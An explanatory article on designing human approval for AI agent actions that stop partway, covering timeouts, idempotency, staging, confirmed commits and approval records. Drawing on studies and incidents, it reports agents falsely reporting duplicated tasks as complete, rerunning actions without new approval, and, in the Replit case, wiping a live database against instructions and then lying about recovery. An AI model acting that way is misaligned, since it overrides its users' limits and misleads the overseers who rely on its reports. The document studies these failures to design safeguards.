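# Human approval of AI agent actions that fail partway

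## What an approval covers and how an approved action can stop halfway

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions and other programs carry them out. Companies can use agents to pay invoices, update customer records, send messages or change live computer systems. Because mistakes can cost money or destroy data, a common safeguard is to have the agent stop and ask a person before it does anything consequential. An *approval* is a recorded permission for a stated effect under stated conditions, and the *approver* is the person who gives it and is named on the record. An *effect* is a lasting change that an action makes outside the agent. For example, a $5,000 rise in a supplier's bank balance is an effect, but a change to the agent's own working list of unpaid invoices is not.

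This arrangement is easy to understand when the action either happens as described or does not happen at all. It is harder to say what the approval is worth when the action stops partway, or when nobody can tell how far it got.

### How one request becomes many effects

The language model inside an agent produces text and cannot move money by itself. It acts through tools, operations that a developer has described to it by name and input. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this process as a loop. The application sends the model the user's instruction and a list of tools. The model returns a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs, such as an invoice number and an amount. The application's code (or, for some tools, Anthropic's servers) performs the operation and returns the output, and the model then requests another operation or stops. The returned output is therefore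 the model's only information about what its action did.

An approval step comes between an agent's request to act and the action itself. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes this sequence for agents built with OpenAI's developer kit. When the model calls a tool that needs approval, the software records an interruption instead of running the tool, and gives the application the pending call and the saved state of the run. After a person approves or rejects the call, the same run continues from where it paused. The requested action has therefore changed nothing outside the agent when the person approves it. The approver has seen only a proposal, and carrying it out depends on code and outside services that the approver usually does not watch.

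The single item on the approver's screen may also cover many effects. A payment tool can accept a list of invoices. Some agents write short programs instead of making one call at a time, and *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of one block of code that adds an item to a shopping cart, creates an address and places an order. In a test task from *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026), even recording one invoice meant updating a row, creating a matching record and setting that record's status. For tools that run shell commands or edit files, OpenAI also lets an application store one approval for future calls, so a single click can cover actions the agent has not yet proposed.

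### Why the effects do not happen together

Database designers have long had a way to deal with half-finished work, and two of their terms are useful here. A group of changes is *atomic* if either all of them take effect or none do. When a bank moves $500 between two of its own accounts, for example, its database keeps both the debit and the credit, or neither. An effect *commits* when it becomes lasting or visible to others and can no longer simply be withheld. An email commits when it leaves for the recipient's server, because until then the sender can still delete the draft.

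*The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) traces the idea of an atomic transaction to contract law, where the parties negotiate and a joint signature then binds all of them or none. An approver's signature on an agent's request only permits a set of payments, and doesn't ensure that either all of them go through or none do.

The bank can promise atomicity because one database holds both accounts. An agent's batch of supplier payments touches the company's ledger, a payment provider, the suppliers' banks and perhaps a mail server, which all have different owners. In *A Note on Distributed Computing*, Waldo, Wyant and colleagues (1994) counted partial failure and the lack of a central resource manager among the hard problems of programs that span several machines. No component in the payment example has the authority to make all the systems commit or all of them abort.

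Some actions also cannot be undone. Gray called these "real" actions and gave the cash dispenser as an example. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* classifies financial transactions, deletions and sent communications as irreversible. These are largely the actions a company would want a person to approve. A refund or another compensating action can counteract the effect later, but it is a new action and does not erase the original.

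*Partial execution* is the state in which some approved effects have happened and others have not. If the agent's code fills the cart and creates the address but fails before placing the order, the cart and the address stay as the code left them. An ordinary bug in the generated code is enough to cause this.

Trofimov and Novikov looked for such cases in recorded runs of AppWorld, a simulated set of applications backed by databases. In 13,988 runs, they found 1,897 blocks of code that made at least one data-changing call before the line that failed, or about one block for every seven runs (a single run can contain several). They replayed a random sample of 200 of these failures, compared the databases before and after each failed block, and confirmed partial execution in 145. In 51 of the other 55, the comparison found no trace of the change, but it only partly covered the file, mail and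 payment applications, so it may have missed some real cases.

These figures are good evidence that partial execution occurs in ordinary operation. They are weak evidence of how often a current payment agent will run into it, because one shopping application accounts for 136 of the 145 confirmed cases and only nine of the 200 sampled failures come from models from 2026. An approval step in front of those blocks would not by itself have prevented the failures, since the code fails after the person approves it.

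### Why a timeout is not evidence that nothing happened

In the shopping example, an investigator can open the database and see which changes took effect. Some failures instead leave an *unknown outcome*, meaning the agent has sent a request but nobody can yet tell whether it took effect. This happens, for example, when a payment request gets no reply before the time limit.

A timeout shows only that the client, the program that sent the request, received nothing before its time limit and stopped waiting. Leach, in *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, explains that when a call fails, the connection may never have formed, may have broken while the server was partway through the work, or may have been lost after the server finished but before it could tell the client. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, adds that the request may still be in flight and can take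 effect after the client has moved on.

Li calls two possible true outcomes, *s* and *s′*, observation-equivalent if the response *o* that the agent receives is equally probable under both, P(*o* | *s*) = P(*o* | *s′*), and if every later look-up returns the same result under both until the effect becomes visible. By this definition, when the agent receives a timeout, a request that never ran, one that ran and lost its reply, and one still on its way are all equivalent. By Bayes' rule, a response that is equally probable under two outcomes does not change the odds between them. If the odds that a payment had gone through were even before the timeout arrived, they are still even afterwards. In live systems the probabilities may not match exactly, and an engineer who knows a provider well may have a view on which outcome is more common, but that knowledge comes from experience with the provider,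 not from the error message.

To test agents under these conditions, Li built a sandbox of six simulated services that returns identical timeouts for different hidden outcomes. In one setting, the request takes effect 90 seconds after it was sent. In another, the delay ranges from 40 seconds to two hours, with a median of about nine minutes. In a third, a batch request times out after the service has processed only the first half. A quick look-up may not reveal the outcome, because the search of sent mail lags by 120 seconds and one of the social platforms has no listing to search.

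Standard software practice can make the uncertainty worse. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. Its *Cancellation* (2026) states that a client that reaches its time limit should cancel the request and stop waiting. If the cancellation reaches the server after the work is complete, the server may ignore it, and the client should ignore any late response to the cancelled request. These rules are sensible for keeping connections from hanging, but the client may discard the only message that would have confirmed a payment, and a log entry marked "cancelled" does not prove that no money moved.

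The payment company Verto's *Retry Timed-Out Payouts* tells clients to treat a timeout as an unknown result and not to assume that the payout failed. Stripe, another payment company, goes further in *Advanced error handling*, treating even an explicit server error (code 500) as indeterminate because the operation may have had effects before the error occurred. Other errors are more informative. For example, an invalid access key stops a Stripe request before execution begins. A success message is not always reliable either. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues point out that a service can report success after applying only some of the intended changes. They therefore separate the response channel, which is what the agent sees, from the effect channel, which is what happened on the server.

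Many services partly address this problem with an *idempotency key*, an identifier sent with a request so that the receiver carries out repeated copies of it only once. If a billing service receives the same charge twice under one key, it charges the customer once. The client generates the key and must reuse it for each repeat. The protection lasts only as long as the service keeps the key. Stripe keeps keys for at least 24 hours and may then remove them, after which a request with the same key can start a new operation. An idempotency key stops an operation from happening twice, but it doesn't give anyone permission to carry it out.

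### The forty invoices

Suppose a finance manager approves an agent's request to pay 40 supplier invoices totalling $200,000. The agent sends the payment provider a separate request for each invoice. The provider confirms 24 payments, the next request times out, and the run stops.

| State of the invoices | Number | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Provider confirmed payment | 24 | $120,000 |
| Request timed out, outcome unknown | 1 | $8,000 |
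| Agent never sent a request | 15 | $72,000 |
| Total approved | 40 | $200,000 |

The batch is partially executed, and the outcome of one payment is unknown, so the company has paid either $120,000 or $128,000. If the agent had sent all 40 invoices as one batch request and lost the reply, the whole $200,000 might have been in doubt.

The manager's approval of 40 payments may still cover the 15 that have not begun, and perhaps a second attempt at the $8,000 payment. But if the first attempt went through and the provider treats the second as a new payment, completing the batch brings the total to $208,000, which is more than the manager approved. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) describes this dilemma for agents in general: retrying after a timeout risks a duplicate, but not retrying can leave the task incomplete. The manager may also have approved the batch as a whole without considering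 whether 24 payments alone would be acceptable. An agent might not wait for people to decide what it may do after the failure. In 70.6% of the failed blocks that Trofimov and Novikov counted, the agent rewrote its code and issued the earlier data-changing calls again.

The approval entry lists 40 invoices and $200,000, but the payment log has 24 confirmations and an error. Neither "completed" nor "failed" would be an accurate status for the batch. The agent's closing report is a poor substitute for checking. In Li's experiments, which covered 25,930 test episodes and nine recent models, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an effect. That figure concerns duplicates, not stopped batches, but it is a reason to doubt an agent's account of how its run ended.

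It is unclear who is responsible for the gap between what the manager approved and what happened. The gap is $72,000 if the timed-out payment went through and $80,000 if it did not, and at this point nobody knows which. The manager signed the approval but may have had no role in the payment code, the time limit or the provider's servers.

### An agent with no approval at all

These questions differ from the ones that arise when an agent acts without asking anybody, which the technical standards allow. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lets a model find and call tools automatically. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call, and it requires no particular form of interaction with the user.

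If an agent set up in this way had paid the same 24 suppliers and then stopped, the bank balances would be the same as in the manager's case. However, the failure would have begun with the first payment, because nobody had permitted any of them, and the company would want to know why the agent could pay suppliers on its own. An obvious repair is to add a confirmation prompt before the payment tool runs. In the manager's case, that prompt was already there and worked, and the failure happened after the manager had approved the payments.

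Researchers also measure the two problems separately. Trofimov and Novikov study what agents do after partial execution. They contrast this with SABench, a benchmark that counts changes outside the user's authorization during ordinary execution and does not consider recovery. Both problems can occur in a single run. Trofimov and Novikov observe that the changes a failed block has already made are evidence of what was done but do not authorize the agent to do more. If the agent responds to the timeout by sending the supplier another $8,000 when the first payment had gone through, the company has made an unapproved payment in the middle of an approved batch.

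## Choosing whether people approve before, during or after execution

The finance manager in the invoice example approved a list before any money moved. The approval could also have come later: once the agent had prepared the payments but not released them, while a change was running on trial, or after everything had happened. A later approval lets the approver inspect a result and not only a description, but leaves less to prevent. *Cordon* (2026), a proposal for grouping an agent's steps into transactions, describes the trade-off more generally: an early check can block damage, while a later one can inspect more of what the agent did but may come too late for irreversible effects.

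### Approve a proposal, then run it

People usually approve an agent's call before it runs, and the software holds the call until they do. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* gives sample code for approving an expense claim. The program checks that the amount is above zero, posts a notice that approval is pending, and waits up to seven days. If somebody approves, it processes the claim. If nobody answers, it reports an error and can pass the request to a manager. In a variant for agents that write short programs, the software records the name and inputs of the call that needs approval, then stops the program. After approval, it runs the same program again from the beginning, takes the results of completed calls from a log, and carries out the approved call.

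The approver sees whatever the developer chose to display about the call. The code that displays a payment is separate from the code that makes it, so the amount shown may not match the amount paid. Cloudflare advises showing exactly what the action will do, including every input, but its own sample fills the amount on the approval list with a placeholder of 0. A developer who copied the sample unchanged would show the manager a heading of "$0" above a description with the real sum.

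Even a complete and accurate display of an action may not reveal its effect. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, a command that removes old build files and rebuilds a program. What "clean" removes depends on a file in the project. The approver sees the same command in two workspaces, but it deletes only the build folder in one and the source code and its history in the other.

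To measure the problem, they built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The approvers were language models, not people. A model that read the whole conversation let 17.6% of the dangerous tasks end in harm and blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When the model also predicted the command's effects, harm fell to 3.9%, but it still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. A report of the effects observed in a trial run helped the model tell dangerous commands from safe ones much better, with harm at 7.8% and only 1.0% of the safe twins blocked. These figures don't measure how well people approve actions, such as a finance manager checking a payment list, but a person who sees only the command text also can't see what the command will do.

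If the action fails after approval, everything that committed before the failure stays in place, like the 24 paid invoices, and the approver has no further control over it. The design therefore suits actions that commit in one step and whose inputs show the whole effect, such as a single payment to a named account or an email shown in full with its recipients.

### Stage the effects, then approve their release

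A *staged effect* is one that the agent has prepared but nobody has released, such as a draft email. The agent works on a draft or a copy, the approver examines the result, and the software then releases or discards it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) extends the idea to a whole file system, YoloFS, which holds back all the agent's file changes until the user reviews them at the end of the session.

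Wu and colleagues apply staging to one command at a time. Their system, Caper, works as follows:

1. It saves a snapshot of the isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the proposed command there with the network switched off, and records what the command reads, changes and tries to send.
3. It condenses the recording into a short report, typically under one kilobyte, and gives this to an approver together with the user's request.
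4. If the approver allows the command, the environment keeps the changes. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

In one case, a user asked the agent to run a database migration. The command also deleted three tables, though nothing in its text showed this. The approver blocked the command after the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script.

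Caper keeps the staged state that the approver examined, so the command runs only once and the approver judges its actual result. A *dry run*, in which a service predicts the result of a request without carrying it out, is weaker evidence because the real run comes later and may differ if the tool depends on the time, on chance or on its surroundings.

SABER is a set of 682 coding tasks in which the obvious way of doing the job causes harm. With Caper, 6.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems. Each system ran each task once, a language model acted as the approver, and no attacker tried to deceive it. The result supports showing effects to the approver, but it doesn't establish how often human approvers would notice harmful ones.

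A failure before release has no effect outside the staging area. But staging alone does not make a batch atomic, because the release itself can fail partway. If the agent stages 40 payments and the software releases them one by one, the release can stop after the twenty-fourth.

Staging also needs a receiving system that can hold an effect back. Caper cuts off the network because restoring a snapshot cannot recall anything that has left the environment. Caper can record an attempted payment request, but only the payment provider can prepare a payment and hold it. Staging suits documents, code, draft messages and any payment service that separates preparing a transfer from releasing it.

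### Run provisionally, with reversal unless somebody confirms

Some mistakes appear only after a change takes effect. New router settings, for example, can look correct to a reviewer and still disconnect an office. *Provisional execution* applies the change for a limited time and reverses it unless a person confirms it.

Network engineers have a standard procedure for approving a change after it is made, called a "confirmed commit". *NETCONF Protocol* (Enns, 2011) defines it as part of RFC 6241, an internet standard for configuring network devices. The name is confusing because a "confirmed" commit is one that somebody still has to confirm, as a note in *RFC Errata* (RFC Editor, 2013) explains.

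Suppose an agent proposes new settings for a company's main router.

1. The agent's software locks the *candidate configuration*, a working copy that has no influence on traffic, and edits it.
2. At 14:00 it sends a commit marked as confirmed. The router puts the candidate into operation. If it cannot apply all of the changes, it must apply none.
3. The router starts a timer, which runs for 600 seconds unless the request sets another period.
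4. A network engineer checks that the offices can still reach each other and the internet.
5. If the engineer is satisfied, a second, ordinary commit before 14:10 makes the change stick. If no such commit arrives, the router goes back to its earlier settings.

The engineer can reject the change before the timer runs out by sending a `cancel-commit` request, which restores the old settings immediately. By default, only the connection that started the trial can confirm or cancel it, and the router also restores the old settings if that connection ends for any reason. This protects against a change that cuts off the connection an engineer would need to repair it.

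The rule is awkward when an agent starts the trial and a person should end it. The software can attach a value called `persist` to the first commit. The trial then continues even if the connection is lost, and anybody who supplies the same value from another connection can confirm or cancel the change. But an agent that chose the value could use it to confirm its own change. It is safer for a separate approval program, with credentials the agent cannot use, to hold the connection and pass on the engineer's decision. If that program crashes, the router reverses the change, which is usually better than keeping an unapproved one.

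A further confirmed commit resets the timer, so one sent at 14:07 moves the deadline to 14:17. Enns also allows both the further commit and the final one to include additional changes, so an engineer who tested the 14:00 settings could make different ones permanent. The approval program can prevent this by keeping the lock and sending the final commit without new edits. Without the lock, the reversal can also wipe out changes that other people made in the meantime. Some routers keep a separate startup configuration, and the software must copy the new settings there too, or the next restart will lose them.

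Enns requires the router to restore its old settings after any restart before the deadline, but the wording proposed in the erratum would exempt trials that use `persist`. The RFC Editor has held that wording for a future revision of the standard. A company that relies on either behavior should test its own devices.

Automatic reversal covers only what the router stores. Suppose the new settings open a path for a mail server that was holding 3,000 customer notices, and the server delivers them by 14:04. Nobody confirms the settings, so the router closes the path again at 14:10. The notices stay in the customers' mailboxes because the router can't undo deliveries to other mail servers. Each delivery was final as soon as it happened, even though the settings were still on their ten-minute trial. A payment order sent through the same path would also stand.

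A failed trial thus restores the old settings but doesn't take back whatever outsiders received while it ran. If the reply to the final commit gets lost, the engineer won't know for a few minutes whether the router received the confirmation. If the new settings are still running after the deadline, the router must have received it, provided nobody else has changed the settings since. Provisional execution suits settings that one system stores and can fully restore, as long as the company can tolerate a few minutes of a wrong configuration.

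### Run for real and review afterwards

An agent can also complete the action and let a person accept or reject the result. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, made an early case for this, arguing that people find it hard to check a model's code before it runs and much easier to judge what it produced. They called the later check "post-facto validation". The safeguards in their software were an undo function and "damage confinement", which means limiting in advance what the agent can reach.

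When a user asks GoEX to send a message on Slack, the software matches the text of the request to decide which account credentials the agent may use. The model writes the call or picks one from a list that the developer supplied, and the software runs it in an isolated container. If the user then rejects the result, GoEX looks for a stored reverse action and otherwise asks the model to write one. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that the reversal isn't guaranteed to work. They record whether each one did, aiming for the model to be wrong at most once for each kind of call. Even one failure is too many if the call deleted a customer database. Developers can restrict the agent to calls they know to be reversible.

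GoEX offers two ways to undo database changes. With "reversal", the change takes effect immediately and the model writes an opposite operation in case the user wants to undo it. Other users can keep working, but the opposite operation may not restore the old data. With "versioning", the software keeps the database transaction open until the user decides. This is somewhat slower, but the database can guarantee a return to the earlier state. Although GoEX proposes reviewing actions afterwards, its strongest guarantee comes from versioning, which is a form of staging because nothing commits until the user accepts.

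Emails can't be unsent after a short time, so GoEX falls back on limiting the agent's access, such as letting it read mail but not send it. Patil and colleagues suggest that a user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not let the agent deal with their bank. They also concede that checking the result is not always best. Tasting a cake is better than checking the recipe, but for an audit report it may be better to check the process. Supplier payments are more like the audit report, because a $5,000 credit looks the same whether or not the invoice was genuine.

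*GoEX* presents a design and an argument but no measurements. Wu and colleagues tested a related arrangement by running YoloFS on their 102 dangerous tasks. After each command, YoloFS showed the agent a summary of its file changes and left any undoing to the agent. The agent reversed changes in 66 runs. Of the 36 runs in which it never did, 33 ended in harm. The agent safely completed 22.5% of the tasks, compared with 60.8% under Caper. Because the agent was checking its own work, this result is stronger evidence against self-review than against review by people.

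Current practice for people comes from IT service management, which means running an organisation's computer services. ITIL, a widely used framework, has a category called emergency changes. According to Splunk's *Change Management for IT*, policies for these may allow faster approval, or approval after somebody has applied the change.

The IRS's *Change Management Policy* (2026), which governs the computer systems of the US tax authority and follows ITIL, sets out a stricter procedure. Staff may use it only to deal with incidents of the two highest priorities or to prevent serious disruption. If a critical server fails at 02:00, the procedure would run roughly like this:

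1. Staff assess the risk of the repair as far as time allows.
2. A designated person who is not carrying out the repair authorises it through an expedited route.
3. Technicians make the change, with a tested way to go back.
4. Staff record the change as soon as practicable, link it to the incident, and complete the parts of the assessment that they had skipped.
5. A post-implementation review looks for the cause of the problem and decides on corrections.

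If too few people are available to keep these roles separate, staff must document and justify the exception and use other controls instead. The IRS therefore lets staff postpone the record and part of the assessment, but not the authorisation. Splunk describes looser policies that allow authorisation after the change. A company that lets an agent make "emergency changes" needs to state which approach it means, because the IRS version requires someone to be available to authorise them, even at night.

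People who review an action after it runs can see its real outcome, including consequences that nobody predicted. If the action fails partway, every committed effect stays in place until they look, and other work may already depend on it. Review after execution suits internal actions that the company can easily reverse, and urgent repairs where waiting is likely to do more damage than a mistake.

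### Which to write first, the used approval or the effect

If the manager's permission covers one payment, the software must both mark the approval as used and make the payment. The approval record is normally in the company's own database and the payment happens at the provider, so the program can crash after one step and before the other. The table shows how such a crash affects the $8,000 payment, assuming that the restarted program relies only on the approval record.

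| Order of the writes | What a crash between them leaves | What the restarted program does | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the approval as used, then pay | Used approval, no effect | Refuses to pay without a new approval | Supplier goes unpaid until somebody asks the manager again |
| Pay, then mark the approval as used | Effect, approval still open | Pays again | Supplier receives $16,000 |
| Both in one atomic write | Neither | Pays once under the open approval | None from the crash itself |

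Changing the order in which the program pays and marks the approval as used cannot remove both the risk of asking for approval again and the risk of paying twice, because the record doesn't show when the crash happened. If the program marks the approval first, it will find a used approval after restarting, whether it crashed just before or just after the payment. It can then avoid a duplicate only by refusing to continue, even though the payment may never have gone out. If it pays first, it will find an open approval both when it never paid and when it crashed just after paying. It can then make sure the supplier gets the money only by paying again, possibly for the second time.

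If the earlier $8,000 payment went through but the screen shows the manager only a new request, approving it authorises a duplicate payment. The request has to show that an earlier attempt was made and that its outcome is unknown.

Whether to mark an approval as used before or after acting depends on whether it would be worse to repeat the action or to miss it. A company would normally mark the approval before making a payment, since a late payment is easier to fix than a double one. When cancelling a stolen access key, it makes more sense to act first, because cancelling the key twice does no harm, but failing to cancel it leaves the thief with access.

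An idempotency key reduces the drawback of marking an approval before acting on it. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the software adds the approval to a permanent ledger before acting. A separate program, the only one with the credentials for the action, checks the ledger entry and makes the call. If the call fails, the program retries with a key computed from the approval record, so every attempt under one approval carries the same key. If the call succeeds with no entry in the ledger, the workflow blocks further actions on the same target or asks for a new review.

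Bindschaedler and colleagues note that a valid approval record does not guarantee that the request reached the outside system, and that carrying out an action exactly once depends on how the idempotency keys work. If the provider has discarded the key, a retry could still make the payment a second time. Their experiments rebuilt approval records from past code reviews, translations and writing sessions. The experiments did not crash a running system, so the recovery rules are a sound design that has not been tested in the field.

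The atomic write in the last row of the table is possible when one system stores both the approval and the effect. For example, a single database transaction can make an approved correction to a customer's address and mark the approval as used. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), the receiving service uses up a single-use permission atomically with the effect. A payment provider would have to support such permissions before this could work for payments.

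The same gap can occur earlier, when the software records the manager's decision. Cloudflare's sample code writes "approved" into an audit table and then signals the waiting workflow to continue. A crash between these steps can leave the approval recorded but the workflow still waiting. This is inconvenient, but the opposite order could let an expense go through with no record of who approved it.

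With provisional execution, marking the approval as used first is fairly safe, because if the program crashes before it sends the final commit, the router reverses the change and the engineer can start over. When review comes afterwards, there is no approval to use up, but a crash can lose the entry that would have told the reviewer about the action. The tianpan.co blog post *The Write Side of the Agent* recommends writing a log entry before each change and marking it complete afterwards, so that a crash leaves an open entry for somebody to investigate instead of an unrecorded change. The IRS allows emergencies to be recorded later, which makes sense for people dealing with an outage, but software can write the entry before it acts.

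### A rule for choosing

In most cases, when to ask for approval depends on whether the company can reverse the action's effect without anyone else's cooperation, whether outsiders will see or act on that effect before a review, and how much harm a delay would cause.

A company should stage an effect wherever the receiving system allows it, because the approver sees the actual result and can still stop it. If staging is impossible and the effect is irreversible or reaches outsiders, a person should approve the exact proposal beforehand. If the effect is reversible and its faults appear only once it is running, provisional execution with a short timer is better. Review afterwards suits emergencies and effects that are easy to reverse and stay inside the company.

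| Action | Can the company reverse it alone? | Do outsiders see it at once? | Cost of an hour's delay | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a notice to customers | No | Yes | Usually low | Stage it as a draft |
| Pay a supplier | No | Yes | Low before the due date | Stage it if the provider can hold it, otherwise approve the exact payment first |
| Change router settings | Yes, but not the traffic that passed meanwhile | Sometimes | Moderate | Run provisionally |
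| Relabel internal documents | Yes | No | Low | Stage it, or review afterwards |
| Cancel a stolen access key | Yes, by issuing a new one | Yes, if customers use the key | High | Act under a standing rule and review afterwards |

For emergencies, a rough calculation helps. Let *D* be the cost of waiting for an approver, *p* the chance that the agent's action is wrong, *q* the chance that the approver would catch the error beforehand, and *H* the harm that would remain after reversal, including the cost of reversing. Acting first is the better bet when

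*D* > *p* × *q* × *H*.

Suppose an outage costs $1,000 a minute and an approver needs 20 minutes, so *D* is $20,000. If the repair has a 5% chance of being wrong, the approver would catch 80% of errors, and a wrong repair would do $100,000 of lasting damage, the right-hand side is $4,000 and the agent should act. For an invoice due next week, *D* is close to zero and the agent should wait. These numbers are invented, and real values for *p* and *q* will often be guesses. If *H* could threaten the company's survival, the company shouldn't rely on an average, and should either prevent the agent from taking the action or require prior approval.

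Review afterwards and provisional execution are both forms of *execution-then-approval*, in which a person accepts or rejects an action that has already run. The best objection to them is that the reviewer is under pressure to accept. Accepting takes one click, while rejecting means extra work, an awkward explanation and perhaps a new outage. Colleagues may also have already built on the result. Approval can then become a mere acknowledgement that the action ran. ITSM.tools' *Emergency Changes* says the special boards for emergency changes were often a "rubber stamp" that helped the change manager to "cover their back".

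Defenders can reply that prior approval has a similar weakness. Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of the permission prompts in its coding tool, Claude Code. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, but a person who clicks "yes" that often may stop reading closely. Their stronger argument is that a company can change what happens when the reviewer does nothing. In the confirmed-commit procedure, a change is reversed unless the reviewer confirms it. A company can build the same default into other reversible actions by preparing and testing the reversal before the agent acts, setting a deadline, and choosing a reviewer who did not ask for the action.

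A check after execution counts as approval only to the extent that the action can be reversed. If the agent has already emailed the customers or paid the supplier, the reviewer can no longer prevent the action and can at most start an attempt to repair the damage. The record should then describe the later check as a review and name as the approver whoever permitted the action beforehand, if anyone did.

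## Writing an approval and checking it when the action takes effect

An approver needs something definite to agree to. If a finance manager clicks "approve" under the words "Pay this week's invoices" and a supplier's bank details change ten minutes later, nobody can say whether the approval covers a payment to the new account. A useful approval describes the effect precisely enough for software to check, just before the money moves, that the payment is still the one the manager approved.

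### The fields of an approval

The basic rule in *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides on agent software, is that an approval covers one exact effect on one exact state, never a goal. The slides give the bad example of an agent with full access to live systems and the goal "fix grades and notify everyone". The agent works out the students, scores and recipients while it is running, so nobody has approved any of them. It should first write a full description of the effect for a person to approve. For a make-up quiz, the description names the course, the quiz and the student, gives the opening and closing times, and requires that the quiz is still unpublished and that nobody has attempted it.

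The quiz questions appear in the description as a *digest*, a short code that software computes from a text. Even a small edit to the text changes the digest, so comparing two digests shows whether the text has changed. The approval record holds the digest of the whole description, the approver's verified identity, the time of issue, an expiry time 15 minutes later and a random number that can be used only once. The software does not act if the approval has expired, the digest no longer matches or an earlier action has used the number.

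An approval for the 40 invoices could look like this (the details are invented):

| Field | Entry | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Exact effect | One bank transfer for each listed invoice | The agent does something else as well |
| Targets | The supplier and bank account shown beside each invoice | Money goes to another account |
| Amounts | The sum shown for each invoice, $200,000 in total | The agent overpays one supplier and underpays another |
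| Object versions | The version of each invoice and supplier record on the manager's screen, and a digest of the list | Somebody edits a record after the manager has read it |
| Conditions | The invoice is unpaid and undisputed, and the company's account can cover it | A colleague has already paid the invoice by hand |
| Route | Payment run 118, through the company's usual provider | A cancelled run uses the permission |
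| Expiry | 17:00 today | The agent acts on an old decision |
| Number of uses | One payment per invoice | A supplier receives the money twice |
| Failure clause | See below | The agent decides for itself what to do after a failure |
| Approver | The finance manager, logged in personally, at 14:05 | Nobody knows who gave permission |

The manager clicks once but gives 40 *single-use approvals*, each of which covers one payment and cannot authorise a second.

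Deciding what should cancel an approval takes some care. In an exercise in the UT Austin slides, students design an approval for publishing 120 people's grades, then consider what happens if one score changes. The change cancels approval for all 120 grades if the approval depends on a digest of the whole list, but the other 119 can go ahead if it depends on each line separately. Separate lines make more sense for supplier payments, because a dispute over one invoice shouldn't hold up the other 39. The draft above therefore uses the digest of the list as evidence of what the manager saw, and the version of each record to determine whether that payment may go out.

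Conditions that are too broad can let one action in a batch invalidate the approval for the rest. If the approval required the company's account to hold exactly $310,000, the first payment would invalidate it for the other 39. Santos-Grueiro saw this happen with LangChain, a toolkit for building agents. Five language models each requested two changes to the same support ticket, and a simulated approver permitted both while the ticket was at version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the second approval was out of date before the second change ran. LangChain made the second change anyway in all five cases, but the ticket service refused it each time when Santos-Grueiro's stricter check was in place.

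That refusal was correct under the stated policy, but it would be a nuisance if the two changes were unrelated. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, a strict check that compared one version counter for a whole service refused all nine harmless requests because something unrelated had changed. A check limited to the facts relevant to each request allowed all nine and still refused the six improper ones. For the invoices, "the account can cover this payment" is a better condition than requiring an exact balance.

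### The failure clause

The approval record in the UT Austin slides has no instruction for an action that stops halfway, although the slides list rollback or compensation among the things to record before execution. Santos-Grueiro explicitly excludes completion and recovery from his guarantee. If the approval includes no such instruction, the agent or its developer will decide what to do, perhaps without knowing what the manager would have accepted.

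A *failure clause* closes this gap by specifying whether a partly completed action must stop, continue or be undone. The approver can choose by asking whether the half-finished state would be acceptable if nothing more happened.

| Instruction | When it fits | Example | What else the clause needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | The finished parts are useful alone, and the error may signal a wider problem | Paying suppliers | What happens to the unused permission |
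| Continue | The parts are independent, and leaving some undone is risky | Renewing security certificates on 30 servers | How many failures to tolerate |
| Undo | The parts are of little use without each other | Booking a flight and a hotel | Which reversals are allowed, and at what cost |

An instruction to undo an action needs the most detail, because cancelling a flight has effects of its own and may cost money. The clause could allow the agent to cancel the flight for a fee of at most $75 if it cannot book the hotel.

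For the invoices, the manager might write:

> Confirmed payments stand. If the provider definitely rejects a payment, skip it and continue. If the outcome of a payment is unknown, stop, do not send it again, and ask me. My permission for the remaining invoices is suspended until I answer, and ends at 17:00 in any case.

Under this clause, the software responds to the timeout after the twenty-fourth payment by leaving the $120,000 where it is, not resending the $8,000, and holding the other 15 invoices. The clause includes the word "definitely" because some error messages, such as Stripe's code 500, leave the outcome uncertain.

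Holding up 15 suppliers over a single timeout may seem too cautious. The manager could instead let the run continue until three outcomes are unknown, or until $25,000 is in doubt. Either limit is reasonable if the company is able to sort out that many doubtful payments. The manager should set the limit beforehand, when there is still time to think about it.

The program that sends the payments has to enforce the clause, because an agent can ignore its instructions. The UT Austin slides describe a July 2025 incident in which a user of the coding platform Replit repeatedly told an agent not to change anything. The agent's credentials still worked on the live database, so it was able to run a destructive command there anyway. The command wiped the records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, and the agent then falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data.

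### Terraform's saved plans

An approval becomes a *stale approval* when its conditions stop holding after the person gives it. Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for setting up cloud servers and storage, has an established way to detect this. Users describe what they want to exist. Terraform compares this description with its *state*, its own record of what already exists, and produces a plan of the changes needed. A person can review the plan before Terraform applies it.

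A saved Terraform plan is close to the exact description that an approval needs. According to HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, the plan file contains the user's configuration and input values, the earlier state, the values before and after each change, and the versions of the software involved. Some values, such as the identifier of a new server, remain unknown until Terraform creates the server. When a user applies the file, Terraform makes only the changes listed in it.

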